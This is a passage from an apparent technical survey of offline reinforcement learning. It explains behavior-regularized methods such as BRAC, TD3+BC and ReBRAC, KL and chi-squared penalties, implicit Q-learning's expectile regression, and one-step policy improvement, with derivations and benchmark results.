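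Even a perfect model of the support would not constrain which states the policy reaches. The tabular versions of SPIBB and BCQ avoid this problem because SPIBB copies the behavior policy in any state missing from the data, and BCQ stays among recorded states if the dataset is coherent. With networks, a policy may take an action at every step that is inside the support but has a probability of only 10%. After ten steps it has followed a route that the behavior policy takes once in ten billion episodes. The per-step ratios multiply as they do in the trajectory weights that Jiang and Xie discuss. If that route ends in a state unlike any in the data, the generative model still outputs actions and the Q-function still assigns them values, but no recorded transition constrains either one. Kumar and colleagues left methods that constrain the states directly to future work.

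## Penalizing distance from the behavior policy: BRAC, TD3+BC and ReBRAC

BCQ and BEAR try to keep the policy away from actions that the data don't cover. A simpler family of methods forbids nothing and charges the policy for moving away from the data. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is some distance between the two action distributions and $\alpha$ sets its price. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary value maximization, and with a very large $\alpha$ it is imitation. The methods differ in the distance they use, in how they set $\alpha$, and in whether the penalty also enters the training of the Q-function.

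### BRAC: a penalty in the policy loss or in the value target

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic) to compare these choices. An actor-critic method trains two networks in alternation, a policy (the actor) and a Q-function (the critic). In the variant called policy regularization, only the actor pays the penalty, and the critic fits its usual labels. In the value-penalty variant, the critic's labels include it too:

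$$r+\gamma\Big(Q(s',a')-\alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The critic then estimates the return minus all future penalties. Suppose the policy stays at distance 0.5 from the behavior policy in every state, with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The value penalty lowers every Q-value by 49.5. Because it includes future penalties, it discourages common actions that lead to states where the policy would have to deviate. Under policy regularization, the penalty is 0.5 in each state and doesn't affect earlier decisions.

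Wu and colleagues tested the variants on four simulated robots, each with five datasets of a million transitions from partly trained, noisy policies. For each variant and robot, they searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the setting with the best average return in the environment itself, which a purely offline learner couldn't measure.

The BRAC experiments found little benefit from several refinements in earlier methods. BEAR adjusts its penalty weight during training to keep the policy's distance from the data below a threshold, but in these experiments the weight kept growing, which implies that the policy almost never met the threshold. BEAR was in effect using policy regularization with a large weight, and a fixed weight performed slightly but consistently better. Training with a single Q-network sometimes failed to produce a good policy, but using four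 was only slightly better than using fewer. No distance (KL divergence, MMD or Wasserstein) was consistently best.

The value penalty did slightly better overall than policy regularization, but this may not hold on harder problems. *FOCAL* (2020), which learns from the data of many related tasks, needed extremely large penalty weights to make the value-penalty variant converge on complex tasks. The Q-values became hugely negative and the training gradients exploded. With the penalty in the policy loss alone, the learned values stayed close to the real ones. But *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the Q-values can diverge even when the policy update includes the penalty, and adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this.

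### TD3+BC: squared distance to the recorded action

BRAC's versions of KL and MMD still usually need an estimated behavior policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed it. They started from TD3, a standard online method whose policy outputs one action per state, and added the squared distance to the recorded action:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\frac1N\sum_i|Q(s_i,a_i)|}.$$

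The extra term is the loss from behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate recorded actions. This term gives TD3+BC its name. TD3+BC adds no penalty to the critic. The only other change is to rescale each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The normalization of $\lambda$ matters because Q-values grow with the scale of the rewards, while squared distances between actions don't. With the constant set to 2.5, $\lambda$ is 0.01 when the average absolute Q-value is 250. Multiplying all rewards by ten reduces $\lambda$ to 0.001, which keeps the balance between the Q-value and the distance penalty the same. At this setting, the policy settles 0.125 units from the recorded action if moving the action by 1 unit would raise its Q-value by 10% of the average absolute Q-value.

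When similar states have different recorded actions, the policy settles near their average, because the expected squared distance to those actions equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, this penalty favors driving into it, as does BEAR's single Gaussian.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. TD3+BC's scores totaled 979, against 975 for the best earlier method and 595 for plain behavior cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while the best earlier method took more than two hours. Without the cloning term, the algorithm failed on nearly all datasets except some of the random ones. Changing the constant 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but scores on some tasks fell at 1 and at 4. For every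 offline method they examined, the worst of ten test episodes could fall far below the mean, although a policy trained online with TD3 was steady.

### ReBRAC: two separate weights and four engineering changes

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the penalty back into the critic, with its own weight. Their method, ReBRAC, uses $\beta_1$ in the actor's objective and $\beta_2$ in the critic's labels:

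$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-\beta_1(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad r+\gamma\big(Q(s',a')-\beta_2(a'-\hat a')^2\big).$$

Here $a'$ is the policy's action at the next state and $\hat a'$ is the recorded one. ReBRAC keeps the normalization of Q but drops that of the states. The other changes have nothing to do with distance from the data:

- The networks have three hidden layers instead of two.
- The critic uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and, in related experiments, prevented extreme value estimates outside the data.
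- On the locomotion tasks, each training step uses 1,024 transitions.
- On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze, $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

Tarasov and colleagues tuned both methods on four random seeds and tested them on ten new ones.

| Task group | Datasets | TD3+BC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 18 | 70.3 | 81.2 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.7 | 76.8 |
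| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 12 | 49.9 | 58.6 |

TD3+BC never reached the goal in the two datasets with the largest maze, where ReBRAC scored 60 and 54, with standard deviations of about 25 across seeds. Not all of these gains are due to the second penalty. Tarasov and colleagues changed the components separately in ablations and found that the higher discount factor was vital on AntMaze. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value, compared with 61% at $\gamma=0.999$. Larger batches helped a lot in some domains but made no difference or reduced the score in others.

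### What newer variants change

How much a penalty toward the behavior policy helps depends on how good that policy is. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) mixed random, medium and expert data, kept only the episodes with above-average reward, and then trained as usual. With filtering, the average return of TD3+BC rose from 8,769 to 10,566 on the HalfCheetah robot and from 401 to 1,355 on Walker2d. It fell from 1,767 to 1,616 on the four-legged Ant, where BEAR's return also fell. Filtering improves the reference policy but leaves less data, and in an environment with random outcomes it would also favor lucky episodes.

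The choice of constraint can also become a matter of degree. The *Continuous Constraint Interpolation* work, which the previous section cited for its account of InAC, imitates recorded actions with the weight

$$\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)}{\tau}+\frac{\lambda-\tau}{\tau}\log\pi_b(a\mid s)\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives InAC's support constraint, $\lambda=\tau$ gives a KL penalty, and a very large $\lambda$ gives imitation that favors common actions. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's actions become too improbable under the estimated behavior policy and lowers it otherwise. In training, $\lambda$ typically rose early and then declined. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* reports a total score of 512 for this method on NeoRL2, a benchmark modeled on industrial and medical control. TD3+BC, a five-year-old baseline, came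 second with 449.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the averaging problem in *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by letting the policy produce many different actions in one state. Their method, VRQL, generates 32 candidates and computes a target for each. The recorded action attracts every candidate, and the candidates repel one another, which keeps them from collapsing onto a single point. Repulsion depends only on distance in an earlier method, DriftQL, but VRQL also makes low-valued candidates repel more strongly. A temperature, tuned for each task, controls the size of this effect. At the value of 1 used for AntMaze, a candidate one typical spread lower in value exerts about 2.7 times the force at equal distance. The actor then minimizes the squared distance to these targets while maximizing Q.

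These are average success rates, in percent, on five task groups from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark. Hao and colleagues took the scores of the two older methods from earlier papers.

| Task group | ReBRAC | DriftQL | VRQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 81 | 92 | 97 |
| Ant, giant maze | 26 | 60 | 74 |
| Ant moving a ball | 0 | 65 | 71 |
| Moving two cubes | 12 | 25 | 58 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 22 | 35 | 54 |

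DriftQL already achieved most of the gain over ReBRAC in the ant tasks, so that part doesn't come from the value guidance. When Hao and colleagues reversed the value weights, success fell to nearly zero on two of three test tasks, and shuffling the weights did worse than leaving them out. The guidance relies on the critic to rank actions correctly, and the penalty was meant to guard against critic errors. On two of the five puzzle tasks, VRQL did much worse than DriftQL (10% against 39%, and 6% against 20%).

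### What a penalty on distance alone gives up

BRAC, TD3+BC and ReBRAC came without theorems about the learned policy's return. The closest analysis is in the tabular setting. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of pessimism. Uncertainty-aware methods subtract a bound on the statistical error of each one-step estimate, which shrinks as the data grow. Proximal methods subtract

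$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\hat\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in each state, where $\hat\pi_b$ takes actions as often as they occur in the data, and TV (total variation) is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Write $U(\pi)$ for the statistical error that accumulates along the path of $\pi$, and $D(\pi)$ for the accumulated distance term above, without $\alpha$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the uncertainty-aware method satisfies, with high probability,

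$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\inf_\pi\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)+(1+\alpha)U(\pi)\big]+(1-\alpha)\sup_\pi U(\pi).$$

The last term requires data on every policy, and it vanishes at $\alpha=1$. What remains is small if the data cover one good policy. The proximal method satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2U(\hat\pi_b)+\inf_\pi\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)+(1+\alpha)D(\pi)\big]+(1-\alpha)\sup_\pi D(\pi).$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the last term here too, but $D(\pi)$ doesn't shrink with more data. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that moves 10% of the probability in every state has $D=100{,}000$, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only against policies almost identical to $\hat\pi_b$.

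The method only imitates the behavior policy once $\alpha\ge1-\gamma$, because moving a unit of probability to another action can gain at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in value and adds a penalty of $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is $\alpha=0.01$, which is reached long before the last term disappears. A smaller weight allows some improvement but still leaves a permanent bias. Suppose a million visits have shown that one action is worth 0.1 more than the usual one, and the net penalty for moving all probability to it is 0.2. The proximal method will never switch, however much more data arrives. A weight that declines with the amount of data could fix this, but Buckman and colleagues point out that such a schedule amounts to an uncertainty estimate.

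They tested these predictions on an 8-by-8 grid with random rewards, where a move goes in a random direction 20% of the time. One experiment used 2,000 transitions from policies ranging from random to optimal. Another increased the dataset from 1 to 200,000 transitions, collected by an optimal policy with half of its actions randomized. As the dataset grew, plain learning and the uncertainty-aware method approached the optimum, while the proximal method improved on imitation but leveled off below the optimum.

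For neural networks, nobody knew at the time how to compute a valid error bound, so Buckman and colleagues tested only the proximal method, on four MinAtar games (small versions of Atari games). With 500,000 transitions, plain Q-learning did well on exploratory data and poorly on near-optimal data, and imitation did the opposite. The proximal method did well on both and often beat both. The exception was Freeway, where it stayed close to imitation, as the theory predicts, even though plain Q-learning was nearly optimal on partly random data.

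The tabular theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the fixed point of its update. With neural networks, performance varied widely from one round to the next, and good early policies often collapsed later. Buckman and colleagues needed about 250,000 gradient steps per round to avoid divergence, while earlier work typically used fewer than 10,000.

### Action ratios, KL and chi-squared

The distances so far compare actions one state at a time, but a guarantee depends on how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Jiang and Xie note that if $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is at most $C$ at every step, the ratio for a whole trajectory of $H$ steps is bounded only by $C^H$. With $C = 1.5$ and 20 steps, this bound is about 3,300. It stays moderate only if $C$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/H$. With $C = 1.05$, the 20-step bound is about 2.7, but the policy can then barely differ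 from the behavior policy. This restriction is often unnecessary. In their one-state problem with a fair-coin behavior policy, every policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, even though its trajectory ratio can grow exponentially with $H$.

KL divergence has a further weakness, which already appears with a single decision. Suppose an action has probability 0.0001 under the behavior policy, and the learner raises it to 0.5. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is

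$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.0001}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9999}\approx3.9,$$

while the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)^2/\pi_b(a)-1$, is about 2,500. If the learner overrates this rare action by 1 and is right about everything else, its root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.01. With all true values equal and a KL weight of $\alpha=0.1$, the best penalized policy is proportional to $\pi_b\,e^{Q/\alpha}$, so it takes the overrated action 69% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the probability rises only to about 0.0006.

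The chi-squared divergence works better because it bounds the error that matters. If the estimate has root-mean-square error $e$ under $\pi_b$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an error of at most $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi)}$ in the value of any policy $\pi$. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize estimated value minus $\alpha\chi^2$, and write $C=1+\chi^2(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})$ for the comparison policy. Then

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J(\hat\pi)\le e\sqrt{C}+\alpha\chi^2(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})+\Big[e\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\hat\pi)}-\alpha\chi^2(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

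The bracket never exceeds $\alpha+e^2/(4\alpha)$, whatever $\hat\pi$ is, because the penalty grows faster than the square root. Choosing $\alpha=e/(2\sqrt C)$ makes the whole bound $2e\sqrt C$, which depends on coverage of the comparison policy alone. The same step fails for KL, since a policy can have a small KL divergence and an enormous chi-squared divergence. (Conservative Q-learning's penalty turns out to be a chi-squared divergence in the tabular setting.)

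*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for language models trained with a penalty on distance from a reference model. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and implicitly penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. It scores a response by $\beta\log z$, where $z$ is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Chi-squared preference optimization replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, which adds a chi-squared penalty. The theorem bounds the unpenalized return under single-policy coverage, assuming that the model class contains the best penalized policy and that the implied rewards are bounded. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The analysis treats a whole response as one decision,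 so errors don't build up through bootstrapping.

A method with a KL penalty can still have a single-policy guarantee. Zhao, Ji and colleagues proved one for problems with a single decision in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025). The number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of the usual $1/\epsilon^2$. But their algorithm also lowers its reward estimates where the data are thin, so the KL term doesn't have to supply the pessimism. The bound is on the regularized return, $J(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$. Converting it to the plain return can add an error of up to $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}\,\|\,\pi_b)$, which is 0.39 for a comparison policy at divergence 3.9 and $\alpha=0.1$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this error, but the regularized bound then needs more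 data.

The 2026 theorem for the interpolated constraint covers many steps, but it bounds a return that includes a bonus for random behavior, and it compares that return only with the behavior policy's. It also requires $|\log\pi_b(a\mid s)|$ to stay below some constant $B$. In the KL case, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\tau=0.1$, $B=5$ and an average total variation distance of 0.1 from the behavior policy, one term of the bound alone allows a loss of 2,000, while the return without the bonus can't exceed 100 if rewards are between 0 and 1.

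## Learning values from dataset actions alone: implicit Q-learning

BCQ, BEAR and the penalty methods compute their regression targets from actions that a learned policy or generative model proposes, so the Q-function still has to evaluate some actions outside the dataset. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) avoid this with IQL, which trains its value functions only on state-action pairs from the dataset.

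An easy way to learn values from dataset actions alone is to bootstrap from the next recorded action $a'$, using the label $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$. Squared error fits the average label, so this procedure, known as SARSA, learns the Q-function of the behavior policy, including the effects of that policy's mistakes. IQL also uses the recorded actions, but it replaces the average over them with a statistic that gives more weight to the best ones.

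### Expectiles in place of a maximum

The expectile of a random variable $X$ at level $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the number $m$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_\tau(X-m)\big],\qquad L_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2 .$$

The $\tau$-expectile of a random variable $X$ is the value $m$ that minimizes the expected squared error between $X$ and $m$, with errors weighted by $\tau$ when $X$ is above $m$ and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. At $\tau=0.5$ the expectile is the mean, and it increases with $\tau$.

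Suppose the behavior policy takes an action worth 1 with probability 0.1 and an action worth 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.1\,\tau(1-m)=0.9\,(1-\tau)\,m$, so

$$m=\frac{0.1\,\tau}{0.1\,\tau+0.9\,(1-\tau)} .$$

| Level $\tau$ | Expectile, good action at 10% | Expectile, good action at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
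| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Both columns approach 1, the value of the best action, as the level approaches 1, but a rarer good action requires a higher level to get equally close. Gradient descent on this loss needs only actions sampled from the dataset, without a density model or a search over actions.

### Why IQL needs two regressions

IQL alternates between a state-value function $V$ and a Q-function:

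$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],\qquad \min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

IQL uses two regressions instead of the simpler option of applying the expectile loss directly to the label $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, because that label also varies with the next state, which the agent doesn't choose. For example, if an action pays 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, a single regression at $\tau=0.9$ would value it at 0.5, above an action that always pays 0.3. In IQL, the ordinary squared error of the Q-regression first averages over the outcomes, which gives 0.1. The expectile then compares actions by these averages.

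The averaging works only if the dataset contains more than one outcome for an action. An action recorded once, with a lucky result, can mislead IQL just as it misleads BCQ's tabular rule.

Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, put the expectile back on the Q-labels on purpose. Their labels add up $n$ recorded rewards before bootstrapping, which spreads reward information faster but includes the behavior policy's later mistakes. The upper expectile offsets those mistakes. In a deterministic environment, the resulting values never exceed the optimal ones. With random outcomes, the upward bias of one update is at most

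$$-\mu+\frac{2\tau-1}{2(1-\tau)}\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected loss from the recorded mistakes and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the label computed from optimal values. The factor on $\sigma$ is 1.5 at the level of 0.8 that they use, but 49 at 0.99. With $n=1$ there are no later mistakes to offset, and only the bias from luck remains.

### The limit theorem

Let $V_\tau$ and $Q_\tau$ be the exact solutions of the two regressions, with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions:

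$$V_\tau(s)=\tau\text{-expectile of }Q_\tau(s,a)\text{ over }a\sim\pi_b,\qquad Q_\tau(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_\tau(s')].$$

For bounded values, Kostrikov and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{\tau\to1}V_\tau(s)=\max_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)>0}Q^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a),$$

where $Q^*_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the optimal Q-function when the agent may take only actions in the behavior policy's support, now and in all later states. The value therefore approaches the best one achievable with supported actions, which may be lower than the optimum of the full problem.

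Changing every input by at most $c$ moves an expectile by at most $c$, so each round of updates shrinks errors by a factor $\gamma$ and the equations have a single solution, $V_\tau$. Raising $\tau$ raises $V_\tau$ everywhere, but never above the best supported value, because no expectile exceeds the maximum. $V_\tau$ therefore converges from below as $\tau$ approaches 1. Since the expectile of any fixed distribution approaches its maximum in the same limit, the limit of $V_\tau$ satisfies the optimality equation on the support.

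*Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same contraction and monotonicity properties for an operator that takes an expectile over actions and next states jointly. In a stochastic environment, the limit of that operator therefore also takes the maximum over possible next states.

With continuous actions, a single action has probability zero, so an essential supremum has to replace the maximum. This is the highest value after ignoring sets of actions with total probability zero. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for values that depend on random noise.

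The IQL theorem includes no coverage coefficient or sample size. It assumes exact knowledge of what every supported action leads to, so an action with probability one in a billion counts the same as any other supported action.

### Fixed levels, finite data and restricted networks

In practice the level stays well below 1. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 on the AntMaze tasks and 0.7 on locomotion and most manipulation tasks. If $V_\tau$ falls short of the value of the best supported action by up to $\delta$ in each state, the total shortfall can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

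Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, worked out which policy has the value $V_\tau$. It is the behavior policy with each action reweighted:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{imp}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}\big(Q(s,a)<V(s)\big)\big| .$$

In the example at $\tau=0.9$, this implicit policy takes the good action half the time, which gives the expectile of 0.5. The weights differ by a factor of at most $\tau/(1-\tau)$, so no action can become more than 9 times as likely as under the behavior policy at $\tau=0.9$, or 2.3 times at $\tau=0.7$. Fixing $\tau$ therefore constrains the policy, although IQL has no explicit constraint. *AlignIQL* (2024) cautions that the correspondence holds only for the optimal value function and certain losses, so it may not hold for a critic that is still training.

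In a finite dataset with continuous states, each exact state usually appears once, with one action. A network flexible enough to fit every state separately would then set $V(s)=Q(s,a)$ for that action at every level $\tau$, and IQL would only evaluate the recorded trajectories. IQL can improve on those trajectories only because the network generalizes across similar states.

Generalization can also distort IQL's value estimates. Suppose the network can't distinguish two kinds of state. Every action is worth 1 in the first kind, which makes up 10% of the data, and 0 in the second. At $\tau=0.9$, IQL values both kinds at 0.5, as if the worthless states offered a good action. Ordinary regression would value them at 0.1.

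Errors in $Q$ have a similar effect. If the estimates for recorded actions are off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, their expectile at $\tau=0.9$ is 0.8 too high. This is a milder form of the overestimation loop from the first section, confined to actions that the data constrain. IQL reduces it by using the lower of two Q-estimates. This overestimation may also help explain why high values of $\tau$ often do worse in practice, despite the theorem. Kostrikov and colleagues point to the harder optimization problem at high $\tau$, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau=0.7$ as balancing exploitation of the best observed actions against the noise in finite samples.

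Avoiding unseen actions does not prevent divergence either. The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has one action per state, so every expectile equals the mean. If both of IQL's functions have the form $(w,2w)$, IQL follows the same fitted procedure as the example and also diverges. A guarantee for IQL with a restricted function class would need an assumption like Bellman completeness for both regressions.

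*QHyer* (2026) gives a finite-sample analysis of a related method for reaching goals. It splits the error into two parts: the gap between the expectile and the maximum of the true values, and the error from computing the expectile with estimated values. The analysis assumes that the expectile is Lipschitz, meaning that small changes in its inputs cause proportionally small changes in the result. This assumption is mild, given the property of expectiles used in the limit theorem. The analysis also requires accurate estimates for all states, actions, goals and time steps at once, which is much harder to satisfy. IQL's regressions control only an average error over the data. The expectile in *QHyer* is also taken over recorded continuations of the same state and action, while IQL's is taken over different actions, so the result does not apply directly to IQL. Ghanem and Ghogho leave out sampling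 error and function approximation, and note that earlier analyses of IQL make similar idealizations.

### From values to a policy

The two value functions don't say how to act, so IQL needs a separate step, policy extraction. It uses advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

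With $\beta=0$ this is plain behavior cloning. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, the solution is proportional to $\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, the same policy that a KL penalty of weight $1/\beta$ produces. Extraction therefore brings back one of the penalties from the previous section. But the policy doesn't affect the value functions, so a bad policy can't corrupt the labels.

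The extracted policy generally differs from the one whose value IQL has learned, and the limit theorem covers neither. In the example with $\tau=0.9$, the implicit policy takes the good action 50% of the time. The extracted policy takes it 69% of the time with $\beta=3$, the locomotion setting, and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta=10$, the AntMaze setting.

A restricted policy class loses more. Like BEAR's Gaussian, IQL's Gaussian policy can peak between groups of good actions, and the agent may then take actions that IQL never evaluated. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues showed this on a one-decision problem with three separate clusters of actions, where the Gaussian misrepresented the implicit policy at every temperature they tried. Their method instead samples actions from a diffusion model of the behavior policy and reweights them, though they got better results by taking the sample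 with the highest Q-value. That brings back a maximum over generated actions, but only when the agent acts, so errors don't enter the training labels.

Because the critic doesn't depend on the policy, researchers can also change how they extract a policy without changing how they learn values. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained chains of policies on an IQL critic, with each policy staying close to the previous one instead of to the data. Longer chains helped at some settings on one dataset of mixed quality. On expert data for two robots, their performance collapsed at a setting where a single extraction step still did well.

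### One step of improvement

At $\tau=0.5$, IQL learns the behavior policy's own values and then improves on that policy once. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) had tested this one-step approach a few months earlier in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, with several ways of constraining the improved policy. They compared it with versions of the same code that kept re-evaluating and improving the policy, either in several full rounds or through continual updates. With a KL penalty, one step scored 83 on medium-quality data for the hopping robot, against 53 for several rounds and 54 for continual updates. On random data for the HalfCheetah robot, continual updates did better, scoring 16 against 7 for one step.

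They explain the advantage of one step by treating the error at each state-action pair as a false extra reward. If the error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the same for every policy evaluated on the same data, then

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation starts from $s$ and $a$. Each further round of improvement moves the policy toward larger positive errors. Consistent with this, Q-functions that they trained from scratch on independent data did not show the same overestimation, though their squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behavior policy.

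A single step can miss better actions because it assumes the behavior policy will make all later decisions. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.3, or move to a state where the behavior policy takes the action worth 1 only 10% of the time. Ignoring discounting, the one-step learner values the move at 0.1 and takes the 0.3. IQL at $\tau=0.7$ values the move at 0.21 and also takes the 0.3. At $\tau=0.9$ it values the move at 0.5, so it moves and can then collect 1.

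Kostrikov and colleagues found this difference in the original IQL experiments. These are total D4RL scores from 2021, where conservative Q-learning is a method that lowers the estimated values of out-of-distribution actions:

| Task group | One-step | TD3+BC | Conservative Q-learning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | 685 | 677 | 699 | 692 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 125 | 164 | 304 | 378 |

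The locomotion data contain many near-optimal trajectories, so one step of policy improvement is nearly enough. The data for the larger mazes contain few or none, so the learner has to join pieces of different trajectories. On the two datasets with the largest maze, the one-step method scored 0 and IQL scored 40 and 48. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did not prove when one step works better than several, but suggested that more steps help when the data cover the state-action space well.

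These scores are now out of date, but researchers still build on IQL's value functions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses them to estimate reward and handles safety separately.

### Deriving similar updates from a penalty

IQL started from the wish to avoid unseen actions, with no explicit pessimism. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, reached similar updates from a penalized return:

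$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha f\Big(\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

If $\pi$ stays inside the support of $\pi_b$, and $f$ is differentiable with $f(1)=0$ and $xf(x)$ strictly convex, then the best policy is the behavior policy times a weight that depends only on the value functions. The learner can therefore estimate everything from recorded actions, and the exact update is a contraction. Like the IQL theorem, this result does not cover finite samples or restricted networks.

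The choice $f(x)=x-1$ makes the expected penalty in each state the chi-squared divergence from the previous section, and gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\max\Big\{\frac12+\frac{Q^*(s,a)-U^*(s)}{2\alpha},\,0\Big\},$$

where $U^*$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Actions valued more than $\alpha$ below $U^*$ get probability zero, whereas IQL's expectile always gives them some weight.

The exact method needs three networks. The practical version, sparse Q-learning, removes one by assuming that the average of $\pi^*/\pi_b$ under $\pi^*$ is 1. That average equals $1+\chi^2(\pi^*)$, so the assumption holds exactly only if the policy equals the behavior policy. In the example with values 0 and 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the best penalized policy takes the good action 55% of the time and has a penalized value of 0.325, but sparse Q-learning sets $V=0.1$, the behavior policy's value. The approximation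 underestimates the penalized value, but the theorem for the exact method no longer applies to sparse Q-learning.

With $f=\log$, the penalty is the KL divergence, and the value function becomes

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big].$$

The policy implied by the exponential loss has the same form as IQL's advantage-weighted policy, so value learning and policy extraction are consistent. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that this loss can be unstable in practice.

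Xu and colleagues interpret IQL's level $\tau$ as setting the strength of such a penalty, which would explain why values near 1 can hurt performance. However, their derivation yields losses that only resemble the expectile loss. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses an entropy bonus, gives up some of IQL's protection because its state-value function learns from actions sampled by the current policy, and early in training some of those can still lie outside the data.

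## Subtracting an uncertainty bonus in tabular and linear problems: VI-LCB and PEVI

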